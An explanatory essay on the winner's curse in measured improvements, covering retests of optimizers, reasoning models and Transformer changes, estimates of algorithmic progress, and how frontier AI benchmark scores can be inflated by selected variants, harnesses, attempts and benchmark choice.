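Suppose a company tests 100 features. Half of them do nothing, and the other half each raise bookings by 0.2%. The noise is 0.1 percentage points, and the company launches every feature with a measured gain above 0.196%. It will launch about 27 features, and their measured gains will add up to 7.4%, but their true gains will add up to only 5.2%. Almost all of the launched features work, so the company has made good decisions but overstated the features' total benefit.

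The formula depends on the true gains, which the company does not know, so a correction has to use estimates instead. The company can also measure the gain directly by withholding all the new features from a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. This comparison is unbiased if the company reports the result whatever it is.

Publication bias matters less here because a company can keep a record of every experiment, including those that led to no launch. Real changes can still make the total differ from the sum of the original gains. Two features may solve the same problem, so the second adds little once the first is in place, or users may lose interest in a feature after a few weeks. A company that finds a smaller total in its comparison group should therefore first subtract the overstatement expected from selection, and attribute only the rest of the shortfall to such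 changes.

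## How reported improvements in AI methods fared when retested

When other researchers retest new AI methods under equal conditions, most published gains shrink and some disappear. The winner's curse is only one possible reason. The replications in psychology could not separate luck from the other reasons, but machine-learning researchers can run the old and new methods side by side and change one thing at a time.

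| Cause | What went wrong | Retest that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection on noise | The inventors reported the luckiest of several runs or variants | Repeat the same comparison with new random seeds |
| Weak baseline | They tuned the new method more carefully than the old one | Tune both equally well |
| Scale | The method helps small models more than large ones | Repeat the comparison with larger models |
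| Leaked test data | The model saw the test questions during training | Use equally hard questions written after the training |

The winner's curse refers only to the inflation that comes from selecting on noise. Retesting a method with new random seeds does not remove all of this inflation, because the method may also have been lucky in the questions on its test. Retesting on new questions removes that luck, but it also removes any benefit from memorized answers, so a smaller improvement on the new questions could be due to either or both.

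### Training speed-ups

An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Most developers of language models use one called AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten papers that claimed a newer optimizer was faster. Eight claimed a speed-up of 2×, one 3× and one 1.4×.

Wen and colleagues retested ten alternatives to AdamW on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on one to eight times the usual amount of text, about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter. On the smaller models, they tuned every optimizer separately. They varied one setting at a time, kept a change only if it lowered the model's prediction error by more than 0.003, and continued until no change did. To calculate a speed-up, they estimated how much text AdamW would need to match the new optimizer's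 final error, then divided this by the amount the new optimizer had used.

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones were about 1.3 times as fast on models of up to 520 million parameters and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At the largest size, the gain no longer showed up on ten benchmarks, where models trained with AdamW averaged 67.15% and those trained with Muon, one of the best alternatives, averaged 66.98%.

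A weak baseline explains much of the difference. Many of the earlier papers had copied AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, AdamW became up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, a gain as large as the typical claim for a new optimizer. The inventors of Soap, who had tuned AdamW separately, claimed a 1.4× speedup, which was among the claims closest to the retested result.

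Tuning the baseline does not always make a comparison fair. The original tests of the optimizer Sophia used the best learning rate found for the baseline, AdamW, but the software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made an unusually low rate look best. With fully shuffled text, Sophia had no significant advantage over AdamW on models below half a billion parameters. Comparing unfinished runs can also mislead, because the ranking of two optimizers may reverse towards the end of training.

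Unequal tuning can also produce a winner's curse, since every extra setting is another candidate. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the settings' true scores and the measurement noise each have a standard deviation of one point. If the inventors try 20 settings of the new method and only one of the old, the best result for the new method will be 2.6 points higher on average. Half of this lead is luck, which a rerun with new seeds would remove. The other half is a real benefit of tuning, and disappears only when someone tunes the old method too.

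The learning-rate experiment and the series of model sizes isolate the effects of a weak baseline and of scale, respectively. Neither shows how much luck contributed to the original papers' results. The effect of scale is also uncertain beyond the sizes tested. Wen and colleagues predict from 16 runs that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion parameters, but the developers of Kimi K2, a much larger model, chose a variant of Muon.

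Careful retests can also disagree about which method is best. In 2025, Semenov and co-authors found that Mars and AdEMaMix beat Muon, while Wen and colleagues, who tested many of the same optimizers, found Muon clearly ahead of Mars. Wen and colleagues think that batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates, explains most of the disagreement. Semenov's team did its most thorough tuning with batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while Wen's team used batches of at least 400,000. The ranking also depends on the amount of training text. Muon did best with the usual amount, but Soap and Kron overtook it with eight times as much.

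### The noise of a 30-question test

Many groups have tried to improve the mathematical reasoning of small models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to practice problems. They often measured progress on AIME'24, a set of 30 questions from a school mathematics competition, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a model that many of these groups had started from, on AIME'24 with ten random seeds. The seed affected only the random choices the model made while answering. The model averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs.

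Someone who reported the best of ten such runs would overstate the model's accuracy by about

4.8 × κ₁₀ = 4.8 × 1.54 ≈ 7.4 points.

The same model would then appear to score 36.1%. In the retest, the best of nine models that other groups had developed from it averaged 37.0%, so picking a lucky seed can produce nearly as large an apparent gain as the most successful retraining. This inflation is much smaller on longer tests. On MATH-500, which has 500 questions, the standard deviation between runs was only about 0.3 points, so the best of ten runs would be about half a point too high.

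The seed is only part of the noise, because a different set of 30 questions would also give a different score. If the questions are independent draws from a large pool, a single run by a model with accuracy p on n questions has a total variance of

p(1 − p)/n.

For an accuracy of 28.7% on 30 questions, the standard deviation is 8.3 points. Subtracting the variance between seeds leaves a standard deviation of about 6.7 points from the choice of questions. Averaging over ten seeds reduces the seed noise from 4.8 points to 1.5, but it doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of questions. Much of that noise cancels when models are compared on the same test.

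### Reasoning gains after a retest

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested 17 models trained with reinforcement learning and six trained to imitate worked solutions. They used six mathematics tests and ran all the models with the same software on the same type of computer, using the best settings they could find for each model. They ran the small tests with ten seeds and the larger ones with three. The table shows how many percentage points some of the models gained over the model they started from. AIME'25 is a newer, harder set of 30 questions from the same competition.

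| Model | Training | Gain on AIME'24 | Gain on AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| II-Thought | Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero (7B) | Reinforcement learning | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| OpenThinker | Imitation | 18.2 | 18.7 |

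These gains have standard errors of about 1.5 to 2.6 points, based on the variation between seeds. DeepScaleR and OpenThinker still clearly improved on both tests when retested. Imitation worked more consistently than reinforcement learning, and most models trained by imitation also kept their gains on the newer questions.

The developers of Open-RS had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but none of their three models was significantly better than the starting model in the retest. Lucky seeds probably don't explain the difference, because Hochlehnert and colleagues list the Open-RS results as averages over 32 answers per question, which would reduce the seed noise to about one point. More likely, the developers tested the starting model under conditions that lowered its score.

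A model's score can depend heavily on how it is tested. One Open-RS model's score on AIME'24 varied by up to 8% between computer clusters. Another model, s1.1-7B, scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another. Scores also fell when the program cut off long answers or left out the prompt format that a model had learned during training.

Lucky seeds may have mattered more for other models. Of the 21 models whose test settings the researchers list, eight had published AIME'24 scores based on five or fewer answers per question. Even with five answers, the starting model's seed noise would be 2.1 points, and choosing the best of ten variants could add 3.3 points. The retest cannot show how often developers chose the best of several variants, because it changed the software, hardware and settings along with the seeds.

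Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning overfitted to AIME'24, because several gains did not carry over to AIME'25. The evidence is strong for LIMR and Oat-Zero, whose gains were 10.9 and 7.2 points smaller on AIME'25, both differences of more than three standard errors. It is weak for FastCuRL and II-Thought, whose gains were only 2.9 and 1.6 points smaller, because seed noise alone gives such a difference a standard error of about 3 points.

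Even a clear drop from AIME'24 to AIME'25 has several possible causes. The models may have seen the AIME'24 questions during training. Their developers may instead have kept the versions that happened to do well on those 30 questions, a winner's curse that rerunning the models with new seeds would not remove. AIME'25 is also harder, and a model may improve on moderately hard problems without getting better at very hard ones. Searching the training data for the AIME'24 questions would help distinguish memorization from luck.

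Developers can also choose which tests to report. OpenThinker2 did much better than OpenThinker on both AIME sets, but it scored 81.6% on MATH-500, compared with OpenThinker's 88.3%. Hochlehnert and colleagues note that it did worse on tests missing from its developers' announcement, and they suspect the developers chose training data to suit the tests they reported.

### Changes to the Transformer

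In an earlier retest, *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave and co-authors examined methods that learn to judge how similar two items are. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and co-authors tested published changes to the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. They report that many of the changes brought no improvement when tested in the same setting, and suggest that the original gains may have depended on details of one program or one task.

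Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the 2021 study with newer changes. By their account, the 2021 study covered more than 40 changes, about five of which gave a meaningful improvement. For the new study, they trained a standard model with 1.2 billion parameters and 19 modified versions on the same text with the same settings, then averaged each model's accuracy over 12 tests. Across three runs of the standard model, this average had a standard deviation of only 0.21 percentage points.

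Six versions beat the standard model by more than two standard deviations, six were worse by more than two, and seven fell in between. Only two improvements remained significant after a correction for the 19 comparisons. Softpick gained 0.9 points and HybridNorm gained 0.7. HybridNorm then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of the three seeds the researchers tried.

This study comes closest to isolating the winner's curse. If all 19 versions were exactly as good as the standard model, the best would still appear about 0.4 points better (0.21 × κ₁₉). Softpick's lead was more than twice that. Zhao and colleagues trained Softpick twice more, changing only the seed, and it led by 0.8 and 1.0 points, so averaging the three runs barely changed its lead. They also ran QK-Norm with three seeds, and its average gain was about 0.6 points, compared with 0.5 in the run listed with the other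 versions. Luck seems to have contributed little to either result.

The repeats also help because the correction for 19 comparisons treats the noise as known, but three runs give only a rough estimate of it. If Zhao and colleagues chose Softpick for its first score, its two later runs need no correction for selection. A standard t-test comparing them with the standard model's three runs gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is good but not overwhelming evidence.

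Luck cannot explain the largest losses. Sigmoid Attention scored 16 points below the standard model, and SSMax and AttnRes scored about 6 points below it. These differences are 29 to 78 times the standard deviation between runs. Zhao and colleagues tested only changes that had been published as improvements, so the original experiments and the retest must differ in something besides noise.

The shared settings may be part of the reason. Wen and colleagues found that even similar optimizers can need very different settings. Lion worked best with a weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW. Similarly, settings that suit the standard Transformer may put a modified one at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues kept the settings fixed because tuning each version would bring back unequal effort. Their test shows whether a change helps when a developer adds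 it to a standard model without retuning, but a failure does not prove that the original claim was false. They also tested only a simplified version of HyperConnections because their program could not support the full one.

Unlike the optimizers' gains, those from the helpful Transformer changes did not shrink with scale. Seven promising versions completed training at 3 billion parameters, and all beat the standard model, by an average of 1.2 points, up from 0.5 at the smaller size. Part of this increase could be an error, because Zhao and colleagues trained only one standard model at the larger size, and an unlucky run would make every modified version look better. The ranking also changed, with Softpick falling from the largest gain of the seven to the second smallest.

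The result of a retest can depend as much on the measure as on the baseline. Sigmoid Attention's prediction error on ordinary text was only 2.4% higher than the standard model's, but its test accuracy was 16 points lower. A retest that measured only prediction error would have missed most of this shortfall.

### Why individual gains do not add up

People sometimes estimate total progress by multiplying the gains from many methods, which also multiplies the overstatements. If ten independent methods are each reported to give a 1.4× speed-up but really give 1.1×, the estimated total is 29× and the real total is 2.6×.

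Multiplying individual gains can overstate the total improvement even if every measurement is right. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much computation various improvements save. A gain of 2× means the new algorithm matches the old one's performance with half the computation. They ran ablations, experiments that replace one modern component with an older alternative, on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The gains included 1.17× for a newer activation function, 1.44× for a newer way of encoding word positions, and 1.87× for moving a normalization step.

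They then replaced four components at once. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modeling before Transformers.

| Comparison | Individual gains multiplied | Gain measured together |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer with an early-style one | 3.55× | 1.33× |
| Modern Transformer with an LSTM | 21.7× | 7.9× |

Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T. Putting an old part into a modern system does extra damage because the old part does not fit with the rest, so the experiment overstates the contribution of the modern part it replaced. The exact shortfall is uncertain. When the researchers used individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the combined gains were 2.7× and 5.9×, still below the products.

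This overstatement would remain even with perfectly accurate measurements, so it is not a winner's curse. A similar shortfall occurs when a company launches two features that solve the same problem.

### Gains that grow with scale

Some gains also change with the amount of computation. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted the curve

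L − E = A·C^(−α),

where L is the prediction error, C is the computation and E is the error that no model can avoid. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. An LSTM must therefore increase its computation faster than a Transformer to achieve the same reduction in error. Dividing the exponents shows that each tenfold increase in the Transformer's computation multiplies its advantage by about

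10^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 2.4.

In the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a moderate error and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one. But the early and modern Transformers had nearly the same exponent, so the newer components gave a roughly constant gain.

The researchers extended these curves to the amount of computation that developers used for leading models in 2023. They estimated a total gain of 3,360× since 2012. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for 352×, and a better balance between model size and training text accounts for 3.7×. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. All the other improvements they counted account for only about 2.6× combined.

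Small experiments can overstate a method's benefit, as with the optimizers, or miss most of it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that is worth 2× at 10¹⁵ operations and 1,000× at 10²⁵, and recommends testing such methods at many scales. A laboratory that keeps only the methods that do best in small tests may discard one that would have been the best in a large model.

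The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large modern Transformers that all use the same algorithm. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a slightly simpler Transformer.

### Objections to the estimate

The most serious objection is to the extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post about an earlier version of the results, calls it heroic to extend experiments on small models across five orders of magnitude. The Transformer's advantage grows by a factor of 2.4 with each order of magnitude, so those five alone multiply it by about 80. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger but kept the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, their total ranged from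 485× to 35,860×.

The LSTM may also be a weak baseline. Gundlach and colleagues tuned its learning rate with the same procedure they used for the Transformer. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change the LSTM's exponent. Even a small error in that exponent would greatly change the extrapolated result.

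Agreement with other estimates provides only limited support. An earlier statistical analysis of hundreds of published models, by Ho and co-authors, put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000×, about 6.5 times the new figure. That number is also uncertain, because better-funded laboratories may have better algorithms too, which makes it hard to separate the effect of algorithms from that of computation. One critic argues that the total could be about ten times too high.

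Other writers accept the main finding but draw different conclusions from it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* says that changes to the core learning algorithm amount to the Transformer plus perhaps another 10× improvement since 2018. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) agrees that progress has mainly helped large models, and considers an extreme case in which better algorithms, even those from automated research, help only once enough computation is available.

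The estimate also leaves out improvements in training data and in the further training that turns a language model into a useful assistant. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data has mattered far more than most recent changes to architectures and optimizers. The writer of the Epoch AI post finds this plausible because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and gains that depend on scale cannot easily explain that improvement. Gundlach and colleagues did not test different datasets, partly because a model's prediction error on one dataset is hard to compare with its error on another. They cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three, although the researchers who made the comparison claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset.

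## How far frontier AI scores overstate real advances

A laboratory trains a frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems of its time) in private, tries many versions and publishes only some of the scores. Researchers therefore cannot rerun its development the way they can retest a new optimizer by running it next to the old one. A headline score usually depends on four choices, each of which can raise it through luck as well as real ability.

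| What the laboratory chooses | When the gain is real | When it is not |
|---|---|---|
| A variant of the model | The variants differ in quality, and the laboratory releases the one it tested | The variants are equally good, and one of them was lucky |
| A harness and its settings | Users can work with the same harness | The laboratory tuned the harness to that one test |
| The number of attempts | Users can tell which attempt succeeded | Only someone with the answer key can tell |
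| The benchmarks to show | The other benchmarks show a similar lead | The laboratory left out those where the model did worse |

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from who beats whom. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of their contests.

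In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million contests between 243 models on Chatbot Arena. They found that some companies tested many variants under aliases and published only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for images. Google tested ten in the first three months of the year. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

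The paper's simulation of the benefit is hard to interpret. It gives a rise of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. If the scores are normally distributed, these figures require standard deviations of 65 and 27 points. Arena, which runs the site, replied that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. The simulated variants also seem to differ in true strength. If they do, part of the rise comes from choosing a better model rather than from overstating its score.

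In an experiment on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of about 21 points. If these are 95% margins, the standard error of each score is about 11 points, and a difference of 17 points is unremarkable, as Arena correctly objected. But ordinary noise is enough to cause a winner's curse. With a standard error of 11 points, the higher of two identical copies' scores is on average 6 points too high, and the highest of 27 is 22 points too high.

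Arena estimates that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes inflates its score by about 11 points, which would raise a model's share of wins against an equal from 50% to 51.6%. It adds that the bias fades as new visitors vote. Those votes retest the model, but the bias fades slowly if the site keeps counting the old ones. If the winner collected 3,000 votes before its release and every vote has equal weight, 7 of the 11 points remain after 2,000 new votes and 1 point remains after 27,000. If a company tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena plans to mark the score as "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. Discarding the votes from before the release would remove the bias immediately.

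Arena also argues that helping companies find their best model is good. In a second experiment, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, about two standard errors apart, so part of that difference is probably real. But users benefit only if the company releases the winning version, which Singh and colleagues say the site does not guarantee.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and Arena is defending its own product. Based on the arithmetic, luck probably adds tens of points at most, well short of 100. But readers can't calculate the correction without knowing how many variants a company tried. Arena says its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any company may submit as many variants as the system can handle.

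Private testing can also raise a company's scores in a way that fresh votes would not correct, because the company can train on the questions visitors ask each variant. When Singh and colleagues trained a model with more Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

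### When the best harness shows real ability

The research organization Epoch AI found that running the same model in a different harness changed its SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a chart of these results with three harnesses. On 500 tasks, the best and worst of three equally good harnesses would differ by less than 4 points on average by chance, so most of a 15-point gap must be real. A harness with better tools lets the model do things it couldn't do otherwise.

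Changes to the prompt had less effect. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, one model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the prompt and the amount of randomness in its answers. Epoch AI found that these differences were not statistically significant. If a developer reported only the 80%, its margin over the lower scores would be mostly luck.

The company that hosts a model can affect its score even more. The Decoder reports that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond with some hosts and below 40% with others. Some hosts rejected requests or cut answers short, and Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if repeated requests failed. Faults like these nearly always lower a score, so taking the highest result gives a better estimate of the model's true ability than taking the average.

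GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how large a harness effect can be. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on unfamiliar games with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
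|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Luck cannot explain the difference between the columns, because the worst score with the adapter is 34 points above the best score without it. Luck may have decided which of the six adapter runs scored highest, but its 99.9% is only 1.6 points above the average of the six. The best adapter run also cost less than the best Standard run, $18,817 compared with $26,098.

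ARC Prize says that the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with features its developer built for it. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, so the mismatch added 37 points to a real improvement of about 55.

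A harness can also work well on one test and nothing else. Epoch AI warns that developers who customize a harness for each model may end up optimizing for the benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, guards against this by choosing and adjusting the harness on a small set of tasks, then scoring the model on a larger, separate set, as described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

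### Attempts, missing benchmarks and rivals' scores

OpenAI also reported that Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, "within four attempts", as Willison notes. A model with an independent 70% chance of success on each attempt at every task would be expected to solve 99.2% of them within four attempts, because 1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.992. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the actual success rate per attempt could be quite different. Allowing four attempts is fair when the user can easily check each answer, as with a password that either works or doesn't. When checking is hard, the success rate on a single attempt is more useful.

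A developer can also choose which tests to show. Suppose two equally good models take 20 benchmarks, and the measured difference on each has independent noise of 3 points. If one model's developer shows only the ten benchmarks where it did best against the other, it will appear to lead by 2.3 points on average. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the charts from the November 2026 launch of GPT-6.2 Astra as somewhat selected in this way.

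Some tests are also private. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding test, compared with 68.5% for its predecessor. OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe the tasks. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with a record of how people checked the benchmark, what they removed and how much uncertainty remains.

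Even a single public benchmark may have no clear winner. GDPx, a test of long professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 11 fields. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Without the three fields where safety filters interfered, Astra comes first.

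Launch tables often compare a carefully tuned new model with numbers copied from elsewhere. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) examines four launches in one week of September 2026. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the companies reported 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Fable 5.1. The top three scores are within 2 points of each other, but scores for the same model varied by much more than that between announcements.

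| Benchmark and model | Score in Anthropic's table | Score in Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench, Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

On AutomationBench, both companies put Opus 5 ahead of Sol, by 7.3 and 3.6 points. Test conditions changed both models' scores by over 20 points but not their order, so a comparison within one table can be useful even when its scores don't match those in another, but only if both models ran under the same conditions. Comparing a new model run with the latest harness to a rival's old published score is unfair in the same way as comparing a tuned optimizer to an untuned one.

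Simple tests give more reassuring results. Epoch AI found that the GPQA Diamond scores developers report agree with independent runs. It puts the standard errors of the measurements it compared at around 2 to 3%, so the comparison could detect a large exaggeration but not an overstatement of a point or two.

### How much luck can add on 43 problems

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and the corrected version of its top level, Tier 4, has only 43. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 configurations of a model that all have a true accuracy of 50%. If their errors are independent, each score has a standard deviation of

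√(0.5 × 0.5/43) ≈ 7.6 points.

For 20 candidates, κₙ is 1.87, so the best score is on average 7.6 × 1.87 ≈ 14 points too high. The laboratory would report 64%.

In practice, all 20 configurations are tested on the same problems, many of which are either easy or too hard for all of them. METR saw a similar pattern with GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the 43 problems divide in the same way and each configuration has a 50% chance of solving each problem in the mixed third, the noise that differs between configurations has a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and the best score is 8 points too high. Running each configuration three times and averaging its scores reduces that excess to about 5 points.

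An overstatement of 5 to 14 points is larger than most gaps between rival models. The top three models on DeepSWE were within 2 points of each other, as were the second and third on GDPx. Longer tests overstate scores less. Xu and colleagues estimate that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, is overstated by only 0.9 points, though their estimate covers luck among published scores and not the laboratories' private choices.

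The rise in FrontierMath scores was far too large to be explained by luck. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives the best score on Tier 4 as about 5% at its launch in July 2025 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If Astra's true accuracy were 80%, there would be less than a 2% chance that the best of 20 independent configurations would solve at least 42 of the 43 problems. The two scores come from different versions of the test because Epoch AI found errors in 40% of the original Tier 4 problems. Even if those errors capped scores on the original version at 60%, the early 5% would correspond to only about 8% on a version without errors.

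A rise in scores can be too large to be luck and still overstate progress. Ganhotra reports that top scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, another coding test, went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then found that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and laboratories had noted signs that models had memorized some of the tasks. FrontierMath's answers or ARC-AGI-3's games could in principle have similar flaws. A calculation of sampling noise leaves out these heavy-tailed errors.

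### Records and trends

Charts of AI progress often plot the frontier, which is the best score so far, so the winner's curse applies to every point on the line. If every point is overstated by the same amount, the line is too high but its slope is correct. For example, if every point is 5 points too high, a true rise from 30% to 60% appears as a rise from 35% to 65%, which is still 30 points.

Changes in the overstatement over time distort the trend in top scores. Suppose all the models released in a year are equally good and their scores have independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best score is then on average 4.6 points too high with ten models and 7.5 points too high with 100. Going from ten models a year to 100 would therefore add about 3 points to apparent progress. Switching to a smaller test can add more. With ten equally good models at 50% accuracy, going from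 500 problems to 43 raises the average overstatement from 3.4 points to 11.7.

The noise in a percentage score is also largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. For the best of 20 independent configurations on 43 problems, the exact calculation gives an overstatement of about 9 points at a true accuracy of 10%, 14 points at 50% and 7 points at 90%. A steady rise in true accuracy from 10% to 90% would therefore seem to slow down after 50%, because the first 40 points would appear as 45 and the next 40 as only 33.

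One lucky score can distort the line more visibly. In the invented series below, each model is truly 3 points better than the one before.

| Model | True accuracy | Score | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 53 | 52 | 52 |
| 3 | 56 | 65 | 65 |
| 4 | 59 | 58 | 65 |
| 5 | 62 | 63 | 65 |
| 6 | 65 | 66 | 66 |

The record score jumps by 13 points at model 3 and then hardly moves for three releases. A commentator might announce a breakthrough after model 3 and a plateau after model 5, although neither happened. The same pattern would appear if model 3 were a real leap and the next three models added little.

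To tell these cases apart, someone has to test model 3 and its neighbors on new problems. Model 3 will average 56%, between the models on either side, if its score was luck, and will stay near 65% if the leap was real. The new test needs about 270 problems to separate these two values by three standard errors. With 43 new problems, the standard error is 7.6 points, nearly as large as the 9-point difference.

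ARC Prize calls Astra's performance a "noticeable step-function change". The 55-point rise on one harness is much too large to be explained by luck, and the adapter results were high at every level of reasoning effort. It is harder to say whether progress itself was discontinuous, because laboratories keep some models private, and a gap in the public series can make several ordinary improvements look like one leap. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz discusses METR's investigation of Anthropic. Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single step when Mythos appeared, with no other change in pace. Mowshowitz thinks the company's internal models are inconsistent with that explanation and point to a general acceleration. METR estimates that the pace has roughly doubled, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

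### Time horizons for long tasks

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

The estimates for leading models are very uncertain because few of the tasks are long enough to be difficult for them. In METR (2026), which introduced a larger set of 228 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. That interval spans more than two doublings, or about nine months of progress at the rate METR estimated for models since 2023 (one doubling every 131 days). If three equally good models had independent errors of this size, the highest estimate would typically be about 37%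 too high. The real overestimate should be smaller because the models are tested on the same tasks, so their errors are partly shared.

The new task set also served as a partial retest.

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |

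The new estimates for the recent record-setters rose, whereas they should have tended to fall if luck had produced the records. This is only weak evidence against a winner's curse, because the old and new task sets share most of their tasks, and METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The change also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mainly because estimates for old models went down while those for new ones went up.

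Because the horizon grows exponentially, only a large error changes the trend much. Suppose the true horizon doubles every four months for two years, a 64-fold increase. If the last model's horizon is overstated by 50% and the first one's is correct, the measured doubling time is 3.6 months instead of four. If both are overstated by 50%, the measured doubling time is still four months.

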